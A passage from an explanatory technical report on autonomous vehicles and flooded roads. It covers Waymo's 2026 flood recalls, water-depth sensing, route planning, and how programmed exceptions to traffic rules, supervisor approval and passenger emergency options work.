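The most troublesome case arises when the car has already reached the water. The minutes spent getting there no longer count, so the car can enter water that its own planner would have avoided from further away. Suppose that 2 minutes of driving remain on the far side of the dip and turning back would take 20. The software detects water and puts the chance that it is too deep at 5%. The planner adds 15 minutes for that risk, making 17 minutes for going on, so the car continues. With the same 5% chance at the start of the trip, the planner would have put route A at 27 minutes and chosen B.

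Combining the two kinds of exception removes most of this problem. The planner can penalize roads with a flood chance of up to, say, 5% and delete those with a higher chance. It can also delete any road where a car has detected water of unknown depth, even if turning back is very inconvenient.

### When no acceptable route remains

If the planner deletes enough roads, the graph splits into disconnected parts and the search finds no route. Replacing the bans with very large penalties and searching again always produces a route, but it may go through the deepest water in the city, because the search returns the route with the lowest total penalty, however high that total is.

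It is safer to accept the result and change the trip. Before departure, the company can refuse the ride or offer to drop the passenger on the near side of the water, which costs little because the passenger is still indoors. During the trip, the planner needs a new destination: a place it can still reach, out of the traffic and above the water, where the passenger can get out. Ideally it should check throughout the trip that such a place exists. A neighbourhood with one low road in and out may be reachable at noon and cut off at half past, so a car should not enter it in heavy rain merely because the way in is dry. (An evacuation may justify more risk than this.)

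San Francisco's storm of 18 November 2026 showed some of what can happen when cars avoid water without a good plan for where to go instead. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reported that a rider, Edward Frazer, had spent an hour and a half trying to get from North Beach to Mission Bay. His car had pulled over about ten times as it came to flooded streets, and he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. Another Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from the manholes on Oak Street, beside the Panhandle, and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use.

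Neither car drove into deep water, so both arguably did what a simple ban requires. The harm came from stopping repeatedly, or in the wrong place. But driving on was not clearly the better choice. That same morning, firefighters rescued two people whose cars had become stuck in floodwater at Alemany and Bayshore Boulevards.

### San Antonio and the recall

The opposite failure had led to the San Antonio recall that spring, after an empty Waymo entered a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. Manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood carried the car into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends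 robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* noted that this was the second flood incident in a month for the company's San Antonio cars.

So the sensors had detected the water, but the software responded wrongly. Slowing down is the right response to a large puddle, but a car that only slows down for a flood still drives into the water. Waymo's report gives no cause. A spokesperson quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) said only that the company had found "an area of improvement" concerning flooded lanes on higher-speed roads.

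The comparison at the water's edge described above could explain the defect. If the software estimated that the water was probably shallow, and factored in the risk of being hit from behind after stopping on a fast road, it could have rated driving on as the safer choice. This would also explain why the defect concerned faster roads, where a sudden stop is more dangerous. But this is a guess, and a plain programming error could have produced the same behaviour.

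The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- or sixth-generation system that could drive without a person at the wheel. Waymo had applied an interim remedy to all of them on the day of the incident, before its safety board decided on the recall. The remedy used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded fast road. These route exceptions applied at particular times and places, so Waymo did not have to ban the roads permanently. The report describes no change to what a car does once it has detected water.

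In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. No such report appears to have become public by late November 2026. The Los Angeles Times article on that month's storms mentioned only the tighter weather limits and the software safeguards that Waymo had said it was working on.

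Waymo has finished another recall much faster. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo decided on 8 June to recall cars that had entered freeway construction zones, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software. The update did not settle the problem, however. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the remedy for November's recall over closed lanes was again unfinished. The flood remedy may be taking longer because the depth of a flood is usually hidden, whereas cones and closure signs are visible objects that software can learn to recognise.

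### Atlanta and the six-city pause

Less than a month after the interim remedy, on the afternoon of 20 May, heavy rain and drains clogged with debris caused flash floods across Atlanta, and an empty Waymo got stuck in the water. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reported Waymo's explanation that the car was caught before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's own triggers could take effect. By contrast, Waymo's Christmas pause in San Francisco had followed an official warning.

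If the explanation is right, the weather controls failed because they had no timely signal to act on, which left the car's own reaction as the only protection. In Quartz's *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta service* (2026), Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", which doesn't make clear whether it stopped in front of the water or in it. AccuWeather described videos of at least one Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. A car may have stopped in time and the water may then have risen around it, but in that case it stopped somewhere too low.

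The explanation also covers only one car. Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was a passenger in another Waymo that day, and AccuWeather says it drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded. A sudden storm may excuse the first flooded street but is a weaker excuse for later ones. Once a car has met one flood, it has good evidence that other low roads nearby are under water, and the planner should immediately increase the time penalty it gives them for flood risk. If the flood chance for a 12-minute route rises from 0.5% to 10%, its time including the penalty goes from 13.5 to 42 minutes, and most detours within a city become worth taking.

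Human drivers also struggled with the sudden flooding in Atlanta. The water completely submerged several ordinary cars, and the authorities closed the northbound lanes of the Downtown Connector, the main freeway through the city. Neither Waymo nor the reporters compared how often robotaxis and human drivers got stuck.

Waymo paused its service in Atlanta and then, with more heavy rain forecast across the South, in other cities. AccuWeather lists Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, while CBS News leaves out Nashville. Service had already resumed in some of these cities when AccuWeather's article appeared. Pausing service across whole cities is crude but sensible for a company that has just learned it cannot tell in time which roads will flood.

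Waymo also said it would limit access to areas where flash floods could occur, a smaller-scale ban. NHTSA told reporters it was in touch with the company and prepared to act if necessary.

### Why a car cannot easily measure the depth of water

Floodwater lifts a car, which reduces its tyres' grip on the road. For example, an electric car might weigh 2,200 kg and have an underbody of 8 m², about 15 cm above the road. For every 10 cm the water rises above the underbody, the car displaces 0.8 m³ of water. This supports 800 kg, or 36% of the car's weight, and the tyres lose grip in the same proportion. The car floats in about 43 cm of water, at least until it fills up, and a current can push it off the road at a much shallower depth. A planner therefore needs a depth estimate accurate to within about 10 cm while the car is still far enough away to stop.

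Cameras record the water's surface, which looks much the same whether the water is 5 cm or 50 cm deep. Waymo (2022) lists reflections from wet roads among the effects of weather on its cameras. A reflection of the sky can make a thin film of water look like a pond.

Lidar has trouble measuring the depth of floodwater because its beam meets the surface at a very flat angle. If the surface is smooth, about 54% of the light from a laser mounted 2 m above the road should reflect away from the car when the water is 20 m ahead, and about 81% when it is 59 m ahead. A car travelling at 40 mph needs roughly 59 m to stop on a wet road, by the formula in the section on weather limits. Mud blocks most of the light that enters the water, and water also absorbs the near-infrared light that car lidars use. This often leaves a gap in the point cloud, which is a sign that something is unusual about the road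 but doesn't indicate how deep the water is. Car radar does not reach the bottom either, because water absorbs its waves within a few millimetres.

A better method is to work out the depth from the map. Standing water is level, so if the car has an accurate elevation map and can locate the water's edge, it can find the maximum depth by subtracting the elevation of the road's lowest point from the elevation at the edge. On a road with a 4% gradient, however, an error of 5 m in the position of the edge changes the result by 20 cm, enough to make a dangerous crossing look safe. The method also assumes that the road under the water is intact, but AccuWeather points out that water that looks shallow can hide stalled vehicles, washed-out pavement or a fast current.

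The car could also estimate the depth from how far the water comes up the wheels of the vehicle ahead, if there is one. Some off-road vehicles have ultrasonic sensors under their mirrors that measure the distance down to the water's surface, but these give the depth beside the car only once it is already in the water.

Requiring a robotaxi to stop for any water it cannot measure is practical only if the route planner has already kept most cars off the low roads. In a storm, a car may pass a hundred wet patches on one trip. If the software misclassified one harmless patch in a thousand as a flood, about 10% of trips would include a needless stop, often in a traffic lane. These stops would repeat the trouble on Oak Street across the city.

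### Map bans, closure feeds and onboard detection

Drivers had trouble with stale or misleading route data long before robotaxis. In December 2017, during the Skirball fire in Los Angeles, police asked drivers not to rely on navigation apps because the apps were directing people to emptier streets in the neighbourhoods that were burning. An app that estimates travel times from traffic rates an empty street as fast, even if it is empty because everyone has fled. The same could happen with a flooded road that other drivers have started to avoid. A planner should therefore treat a sudden absence of traffic on a normally busy road as a reason to rank that road lower until somebody has checked it.

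Other map errors last for years. Philip Paxson died in Hickory, North Carolina, in September 2022 after driving at night off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family's lawsuit claims that Google Maps still directed him over the bridge two years after a resident had reported the collapse to Google.

Robotaxi companies can get information about closed roads in three main ways, which differ in speed and in the mistakes they make.

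| Method | Delay | How it misses a flood | How it closes a dry road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map ban | None for roads already on the list; hours or days to add a new one | Water collects in a place that is not on the list | The ban applies on every rainy day, including the many without a flood |
| Live closure feed | Minutes to hours after the road floods | Nobody has reported the flood yet | Nobody removes the entry after the water drains |
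| Onboard detection | Seconds | The software takes deep water for a wet road | The software takes a reflection for deep water |

Map bans work best for places known to flood, such as creek crossings and underpasses. They suit San Antonio's creek crossings but not Atlanta's floods, because clogged drains there can put water on streets that normally stay dry. A ban tied to a forecast also can't start until the forecast is issued, which was apparently too late on 20 May.

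Live feeds can cover roads that nobody thought of in advance. American road agencies can publish lane closures in a common format called the Work Zone Data Exchange, and Austin and its neighbours keep a public online map of flooded crossings. But a gauge or a person must first register the closure, and any delay affects more cars as a fleet grows. If 12 robotaxis an hour use an underpass and the closure takes 15 minutes to reach the planner, three cars on average will arrive at the water before the planner receives the closure.

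Only onboard detection is fast enough to protect those three cars. If the first car to detect the water also sends a report that removes the road from every car's graph within a minute, the expected number of further cars that reach the water falls from three to 0.2. However, one misread reflection could then close a major road to hundreds of cars. A reasonable compromise is to close the road at once, ask a remote employee to look at the camera images, and let the closure lapse after a set time unless somebody confirms it. A road that has flooded should stay closed until someone has seen the pavement.

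## Writing exceptions to traffic rules

A self-driving car has to obey the traffic rules on the roads its route planner chooses, and sometimes those rules leave no way forward. Suppose a delivery van has parked on a two-lane street with a solid centre line. The van takes up 2 m of a 3.25 m lane, so a robotaxi 2 m wide cannot pass without crossing the line. Most human drivers would wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and go round, but a system that treats the line as an absolute ban has to wait until the van's driver comes back.

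### Scoring the choice with a rulebook

A rulebook is a set of driving rules in order of priority, which a self-driving car uses to rank the paths it could take. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea for self-driving cars at their company, nuTonomy, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that gives every path a violation score. A score of zero means that the path complies fully, and a higher score means a worse violation. The path includes the movements of everyone else in the scene, so a rule can also score collisions.

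The scores have to rank paths even when the car must break a rule. If a speeding rule gave a score of 1 to every path that exceeds 45 km/h, a car that had to exceed the limit would have no reason to prefer 50 km/h to 90. Censi and colleagues suggest, as one alternative, multiplying the time spent over the limit by the highest excess speed, so that reducing either one lowers the penalty.

Under the priority order, path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, it scores better on a higher-ranked rule. Developers can leave some rules unranked against each other, in which case the rulebook may not determine which path is better. If they rank every rule, the system finds the highest-ranked rule on which the two paths' scores differ and chooses the path with the lower score on that rule.

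The robotaxi could wait, or it could pass 1 m from the van with the robotaxi's far side 1.75 m over the line.

| Rule, highest rank first | Score | Wait | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hit anyone | Energy transferred to people | 0 | 0 |
| Stay 1 m from obstacles | Shortfall in metres | 0 | 0 |
| Do not cross the solid line | Metres over the line | 0 | 1.75 |
| Make progress | Minutes of delay | 10, if the van leaves after ten minutes | 0.2 |

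The paths first differ on the line rule, where waiting scores lower, so the car waits. It never compares the paths on the progress rule, so it keeps waiting whether the van stays for ten minutes or all night.

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) measures lane violations in the same way, by how far the car reaches into the next lane. Its planner first looks for a path that satisfies every rule and, if it finds none, relaxes the lowest-ranked rules first. Here the planner would give up progress before letting the car touch the line, so the car would still wait. A better search cannot correct this, because the fault is in the order of the rules.

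### Changing the order of the rules

The simplest remedy is to rank making progress above staying on the correct side of the line. The robotaxi then goes round the van, but the new ranking applies everywhere else too. Saving a single second outweighs crossing the line by any distance, so the car would also cross it to pass a slow cyclist or a queue at a red light.

Censi and colleagues use a narrower rule, which scores 1 if an obstacle blocks the path and 0 otherwise, and they rank it above lane keeping. A cyclist who is merely slow then gives the car no reason to cross the line. They tried two orders for the rules below it in the planner of a research car, a Renault Zoe, that had to pass a stationary vehicle. The planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked above clearance, but crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when the order was reversed.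 The software must still distinguish a parked van from the last car in a queue, which ranking the rules cannot do.

The order of the rules can determine which vehicle the car hits. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues made the planner respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s. They limited its braking to 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop and could not avoid a crash. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle coming the wrong way. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not decide such priorities alone, and that national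 or global regulations should set the ones that concern safety and liability.

### Weighing the rules against each other

A developer could instead program the car to multiply each score by a weight, add the results and choose the path with the lowest total. The car would then wait behind the van if the delay were short but cross the line to avoid a long one, which is roughly what people do.

This approach is flawed because a long enough wait can justify any violation. Suppose the van's driver is unloading on the side nearest the traffic, and the car can pass only by driving very close to him. If the penalty is 100 for a clearance violation and 1 for each minute of delay, a 101-minute delay outweighs the violation, even though passing that close is as dangerous then as it was at the start. A finite penalty for flooded roads has the same weakness in route planning.

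The total also depends on how far ahead the software plans, which is generally about 10 seconds for a motion planner, according to *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022). Ten seconds of delay add only 0.17 to the total. A planner that does not count the time it has already waited would therefore stay behind the van forever, even with these weights.

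It is possible to choose weights that no delay can outbid. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, give each path a reward, with the N rules numbered from the most important:

R = Σ [a^(N−i+1) × step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N]

Here ρᵢ measures how well the path satisfies rule i and is negative if the path breaks it. The step function is 1 if the path satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. The constant a must be greater than 2, and ρᵢ must be between −a/2 and a/2. With three rules and a = 2.01, satisfying the top rule adds 8.12 to the score, while satisfying both of the others adds 4.04 + 2.01 = 6.05. The ρᵢ/N terms are too small to close this gap, so they only break ties. However long a delay is, it can lower the score by no more than a fixed amount.

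This method is faster than an ordinary ranked search. With N ranked rules, an ordinary search has to solve 2^N optimisation problems in the worst case, or 32,768 for 15 rules, while this method solves two. It produced 7 to 10 plans a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The tests were simulations in which the planner knew in advance how the other vehicles would move, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform on a street where a driver may pull out unexpectedly.

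These weights do not release the robotaxi, however. They reproduce the ranking exactly, so if the line ranks above progress, the car waits behind the van as before. (The version that Veer and colleagues use for planning also replaces the step with a smooth curve, so a path that only just breaks a rule gets partial credit.)

### An exception with conditions

An explicit exception leaves the ranking alone and suspends the line rule only in a defined situation. The robotaxi may cross the solid line if all of these conditions hold:

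- The obstacle is static. The van has not moved for 30 seconds and is not part of a queue.
- The oncoming lane is clear for long enough to complete the manoeuvre.
- The car does not exceed 15 km/h while it is over the line.
- There is room in its own lane beyond the van, and it returns there as soon as it has passed.

"Long enough" has to be a number. The car needs about 27 m to get round the van: 8 m to pull out, 6 m for the van's length, 8 m to pull back in and 5 m for its own length. At 15 km/h this takes 6.5 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 90 m. Adding a two-second margin, or 28 m, brings the total to 145 m of clear road. A cap of 30 km/h would reduce this to about 100 m, but the car would have less time to brake if somebody stepped out from behind the van. (Both figures ignore the extra time needed to start from a standstill.)

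In thick fog, or just before a bend, the car cannot detect 145 m of clear road, so the exception doesn't apply. Asking a remote employee may not help, because they see the road through the same cameras.

Whether the exception is lawful depends on the wording of the traffic code. D'Amato and colleagues would let a car break a traffic rule under four conditions: breaking it is necessary to avoid or soften an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision, obeying the rule would do more harm, and the car does not breach its duty of care to anyone else. They base this on the necessity defence, which lets a court excuse someone who broke the law to prevent a greater harm. For example, if a pedestrian steps out in front of the car, the car may cross a double yellow line into an empty lane. If another vehicle is coming, the car must brake in its own lane, even if it will hit the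 pedestrian. The planned path must also end in lawful driving or a safe stop.

A parked van does not threaten anyone with a collision, so necessity cannot justify crossing the center line. But some traffic codes let drivers cross into the opposing side to avoid an obstruction, and D'Amato and colleagues say that software may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction. Where the code bans crossing without exception, they propose that the company take the problem to the regulator. That would be slow, but it would keep companies from choosing which laws to follow.

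### Layered exceptions in temporal logic

To program an exception, a developer needs a notation for stating when a rule applies and what suspends it. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as G ("at every moment from now on") and U ("until"). Metric temporal logic adds durations, so a rule can require a car to stay still for 3 seconds.

Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, apply it to German traffic rules. They write the red-light rule roughly as

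G((at junction ∧ light red) ⇒ (stop line ahead ∧ stopped))

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". A car at a junction with a red light must therefore be stationary behind the line. The exception for emergency vehicles adds an alternative after the arrow, with ∨ for "or":

G((at junction ∧ light red) ⇒ ((stop line ahead ∧ stopped) ∨ (priority vehicle behind ∧ crossing stop line)))

In this layered exception, the base rule remains, and a second layer defines when a car may deviate from it. A monitor that checks the car's path against both layers can distinguish a justified crossing from an ordinary red-light violation.

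The formula is only a first step, because it sets no speed limit and does not require the junction to be clear. The "or" also means that a car complies whether it makes way for the ambulance or stays put in front of it. Once the ambulance has passed, the exception no longer applies because the ambulance is not behind the car, but the car is now past the stop line and the light may still be red. Depending on how the software defines "at junction", the monitor could then report a violation even though the car did everything right. An exception therefore needs to specify when it ends as well as when it starts.

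Manas and Paschke tested their approach by checking vehicle paths against the formalised rules in various traffic scenarios. They note that driving datasets contain few or no cases of drivers making way for emergency vehicles, which makes it hard to know whether an exception works on real roads.

Every term in such a formula also has to correspond to something the sensors can measure. Software can't detect "overtaking" directly, for example, and has to infer it from positions, directions and speeds. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll's *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) tested rules for dual carriageways on a public dataset of recorded traffic. The rules had looked sound, but the test exposed errors in the definitions of their terms. Even a logically correct rule can fail if a term such as "behind" is defined with the wrong threshold.

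### The UK Highway Code as a program

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) describes a prototype based on the UK Highway Code that handles exceptions more broadly. The researchers analysed all 307 rules of the code and turned those that apply to self-driving cars into 313 rules in the programming language Prolog. The car sends the program its beliefs about the scene, its intentions and a context, either "standard" or "emergency". The program returns a list of actions, marked "must" if the law requires them and "should" if the code only recommends them. In serious fog, for instance, the car must use headlights and should use fog lights.

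The two contexts reflect the traffic code, since most of its rules do not apply in an emergency. But the program returns only rules whose context matches the car's, so switching to "emergency" turns off every standard rule. A robotaxi that switched to let an ambulance past in fog would no longer receive the instruction to use its headlights, unless somebody had written a second copy of that rule for emergencies. A layered exception is safer because it suspends one rule and leaves the rest in force.

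Collenette and colleagues tested the prototype on a simulated grid with a traffic light, a slow vehicle to overtake and a right turn across traffic. None of these was an emergency. One simulated car obeyed every recommendation and drove well. Another, which they called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the legal requirements. It stayed in the overtaking lane after passing the slow vehicle and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. Exceptions that preserve only the legal requirements could therefore produce lawful but dangerous driving.

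*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys the field and finds that most research still covers only part of a traffic code, such as motorway driving or basic signals. Its example of a layered exception lets a car cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". A person would understand that phrase, but a programmer has to replace it with distances and speeds, as in the conditions for the van.

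### Making way for an ambulance at a red light

Suppose a robotaxi is first in line at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it, and traffic leaves no room to move aside. A complete exception could look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The light is red. An emergency vehicle is within 50 m behind the car and cannot pass. The car cannot make room while staying behind the stop line. |
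| Evidence required | Cameras detect flashing emergency lights and microphones detect a siren from the same direction, both for at least one second. |
| Permitted act | The car crosses the stop line and pulls to the side to open a gap 3 m wide. All other rules stay in force. |
| Limits | The car stays below 10 km/h, goes no more than 6 m past the line and stops short of the nearest crossing lane. Nobody is on the pedestrian crossing, and no vehicle will cross the car's path within 4 seconds. |
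| End condition | The emergency vehicle has passed, the lights or siren have been absent for 3 seconds, or a limit no longer holds. The car stops and stays there until the light is green and the junction is clear. |
| Log entry | Time, place and software version; each condition with its measured value; top speed and distance past the line; the reason for ending; the raw sensor recordings from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after. |

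At this speed the car covers 6 m in about 2.2 seconds, and it needs a little longer from a standstill, so a 4-second gap in the crossing traffic leaves a small margin. The end condition also covers the time after the ambulance has passed, so a monitor would not count the stationary car as running the light.

Requiring both lights and a siren reduces false alarms from a siren on a parallel street or a tow truck with flashing lights. But ambulance crews sometimes turn the siren off at night, and the robotaxi would stay in their way. It could refer the decision to a remote employee, who can usually recognise an ambulance at a glance. The rule should also require the car to move when every condition holds, because a rule that only permits it to move would let it block the ambulance.

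The company would have to adapt the exception to each country. Manas and Paschke treat crossing the line for a priority vehicle as a permitted exception under German rules and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which many countries follow. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers should let emergency vehicles pass while complying with all traffic signs, so a robotaxi in London should wait behind the line. The crossing would also fail D'Amato and colleagues' necessity test, because the ambulance isn't about to hit anyone.

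### Testing and logging the exception

The logic is the easiest part to test. The exception lets the car move off at a red light only if six yes-or-no conditions are met: flashing lights, a siren, an ambulance stuck behind, no lawful room to the side, a clear pedestrian crossing and a gap in the crossing traffic. A computer can instantly try all 2⁶ = 64 combinations and check that the car crosses the line only when all six are met.

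The next tests should vary the scene while the car is moving. For example, the siren might stop halfway, a cyclist might ride up beside the car, the light might turn green, or a second ambulance might follow the first. Simulation can produce thousands of versions of these scenes with different speeds and distances, and a test track can add a real ambulance, whose siren echoes off buildings and other vehicles. Developers should also repeat the tests for all their older exceptions, since a new exception can change how the older ones work.

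Xiao and colleagues' *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a way to grade a car after a test run. A computer searches for a path that would have violated the ranked rules less, and the car fails if it finds one. A robotaxi would fail, for example, if it crossed the line when it could have pulled aside without crossing it. But the search assumes full knowledge of how everyone else moved, so it may fail a car for missing a gap that no driver could have foreseen.

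False alarms are so rare in tests that only a large fleet can measure their rate. If each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides meets five red lights, the fleet stops at two million a week, and a false alarm at one in 10,000 would send 200 cars over the line each week. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, the company would have to record about 30 million red lights without a false alarm, which would take 15 weeks. This follows from the rule that if an event does not occur in n trials, its true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The cars can collect the data in shadow mode, in which the software records what it would have done but does not act on it.

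Logging lets the test continue after launch. Manas and colleagues describe systems that record why a car broke a rule, such as crossing a lane boundary by 0.2 m to avoid an obstacle. Investigators can then tell a justified violation from a fault. However, such a record reflects the software's interpretation of the scene, which may be wrong. If the software misidentified a tow truck as an ambulance, the log will show the crossing as fully justified, so the entry in the table also includes the raw recordings.

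A company could also conceal or distort the information. Collenette and colleagues assume that the car reports its situation truthfully, but they point to Volkswagen, whose cars changed their behaviour during emissions tests. An independent monitor would help only if it had its own access to the sensor data.

### Who may authorise a violation

In an automatic exception, the manufacturer authorises the violation months before it happens, as California's general exception for safety allows.

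Germany requires a person to decide during the trip. Its Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since 28 July 2021, added sections to the Road Traffic Act that allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* explains that each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person. The supervisor does not drive, and the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no driver" and "no remote driving" among the law's principles.

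Section 1d defines the supervisor as the person who can deactivate the vehicle and clear manoeuvres for it. Under section 1e, the vehicle must be able to obey traffic law by itself and, as the Library of Congress (2021) summarises, make a safe stop if it could continue only by violating that law. It must then propose manoeuvres to the supervisor and send the data needed to judge them. Under section 1f, the supervisor has to assess the proposal and clear it if the data are sufficient and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The vehicle also has to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would put people at risk.

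If crossing the solid line would break the law, a German robotaxi behind the van would therefore stop, propose going round it and wait for an answer. The supervisor might notice that the van's driver is already getting back in, or that a child is standing behind the van. The supervisor and the software must both assess the manoeuvre as safe, so either can prevent a mistake by the other. With an automatic exception, the software makes this assessment without a human check.

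The German procedure takes time. A thirty-second delay hardly matters behind a parked van, but it could keep an ambulance waiting for most of a red light. The procedure also depends on the supervisor's attention, and someone who has approved 500 sensible proposals in a row may approve the next one without looking closely.

However, not every departure from a rule needs clearance. Manas and Paschke distinguish an exception, where another rule overrides the first, from a violation, where the driver breaks a rule. If German law tells drivers to make way for an ambulance, a car that crosses the stop line to do so is obeying the law, and the duty to stop and ask should not apply. The ambulance exception could therefore run automatically even in Germany, while the van would need a supervisor. This distinction suits the two cases well because the law already provides for the more urgent one.

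There is little public evidence on how well the procedure works. The detailed ordinance on approval and operation has been in force since July 2022, but technological hurdles have kept many of its possibilities from being fully used, according to an undated German notice in a European Commission database. If such services grow, the supervisors' decisions could help identify good candidates for automatic exceptions, such as manoeuvres that they clear thousands of times without harm and rarely reject.

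### Do exceptions multiply and conflict?

The main objection to programmed exceptions is that the list has no natural end. Programmers who write an exception for the parked van then need others for a fallen tree, a broken traffic light and a herd of cows, and each exception can conflict with the others. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software but estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs to check for conflicts, and the 313 rules of the Highway Code prototype form 48,828. The prototype does not check for conflicts and leaves the car to resolve them.

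The two exceptions in this section can conflict. Suppose the robotaxi is alongside the van, in the oncoming lane, when an ambulance comes towards it at 80 km/h. The robotaxi should clear the way, but the van blocks its return. The 145 m of clear road was calculated for an oncoming car at 50 km/h, whereas an ambulance at 80 km/h requires about 215 m. The fault appears only when both situations occur together, so each exception may pass its own tests.

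One reply is that many rules have the same structure. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (2023) sorts traffic laws into restrictions on speed, distance, behaviour and right of way, so that developers can handle each kind once. But the paper demonstrates this method on only four Chinese motorway rules, and motorways have no parked vans, pedestrian crossings or farm animals. Censi and colleagues expect their 200 rules to fit into about a dozen priority groups, which would leave far fewer priorities to settle.

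Another reply is that a ranking resolves even unforeseen conflicts, because it gives an answer for any combination of rules. Censi and colleagues also prove that developers can add a rule at the bottom of a rulebook without reversing any existing preference. The proof does not cover exceptions, because an exception has to outrank the rule it suspends and so cannot go at the bottom. Developers who add an exception would have to retest everything that ranks below it.

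Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that retrieves the relevant traffic laws and has a language model interpret them for the planner. It could adapt to a new country without anyone coding the rules and their exceptions by hand. But the model may invent a rule or misread an exception, and nobody can yet formally verify its answers. According to the survey, it is safer for legal experts to write the rules in a restricted form of English, which a program then translates predictably into temporal logic.

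The objection is strongest against trying to cover everything. A company can write exceptions only for situations that are common or too urgent for a person to handle, and have the car stop and ask for help in the rest. It can also prevent some conflicts with a veto. If the robotaxi may not start to cross a solid line while its microphones detect a siren, it is much less likely to meet the ambulance beside the van.

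## Emergency trips: sick passengers and evacuations

The exceptions for the parked van and the ambulance depend on things a car's sensors can detect in the street. When a passenger falls ill, the passenger, a cabin camera or a remote employee has to alert the automated driving system that the trip needs to change. In an evacuation, hundreds of people may need to leave a district when a company would normally keep its cars out of it.

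### What a passenger can ask for

A passenger in an emergency may want a new destination, a faster legal route, an immediate stop, a call to the emergency services, or permission for the car to break the speed limit. Confusing these requests can be dangerous. Someone who feels faint may only need to get out for some air, but stopping on the way to the hospital delays treatment for someone having a stroke.

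The table follows Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a passenger safety plan that the company sent to the California Public Utilities Commission for approval.

| Request | What a Waymo passenger can do |
|---|---|
| New destination | Enter it on the in-car screen or in the app, at any point in the trip |
| Faster legal route | The plan describes no control for this |
| Immediate stop | Press "Pull over"; the car then looks for a safe spot, and the passenger can still cancel |
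| Emergency services | Dial 911 from the app, or call support staff, who typically answer within 60 seconds and can contact 911 |
| Breaking the speed limit | Nothing; Waymo designs its cars to comply with traffic law |

*Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has an emergency call button above the passengers, on the screen and in the app. The button connects them to an employee who contacts first responders if necessary. Both companies offer a way to get help, but neither describes a mode that changes how the car drives for a sick passenger.

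Stopping can make some emergencies worse, for example when strangers threaten a passenger from outside. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reports that, according to Waymo, riders can contact 911, change the destination or ask the car to pull over. Changing the destination doesn't help if people are standing in front of the car. Waymo warned on a 2024 help page that in such a situation the car might stay where it was until police arrived.

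In the best-known medical case, which ended well, a woman in labour was taking a Waymo to a University of California, San Francisco hospital on 8 December 2025 when support staff noticed what the company called "unusual activity". 6abc's *Passenger gives birth in Waymo on way to San Francisco hospital* (2025) reports that staff called her and contacted 911 while the car kept driving. Fortune (2025) reported that she gave birth on the way and that the car arrived at the hospital before emergency services reached her. Waymo declined to explain how it had detected the problem.

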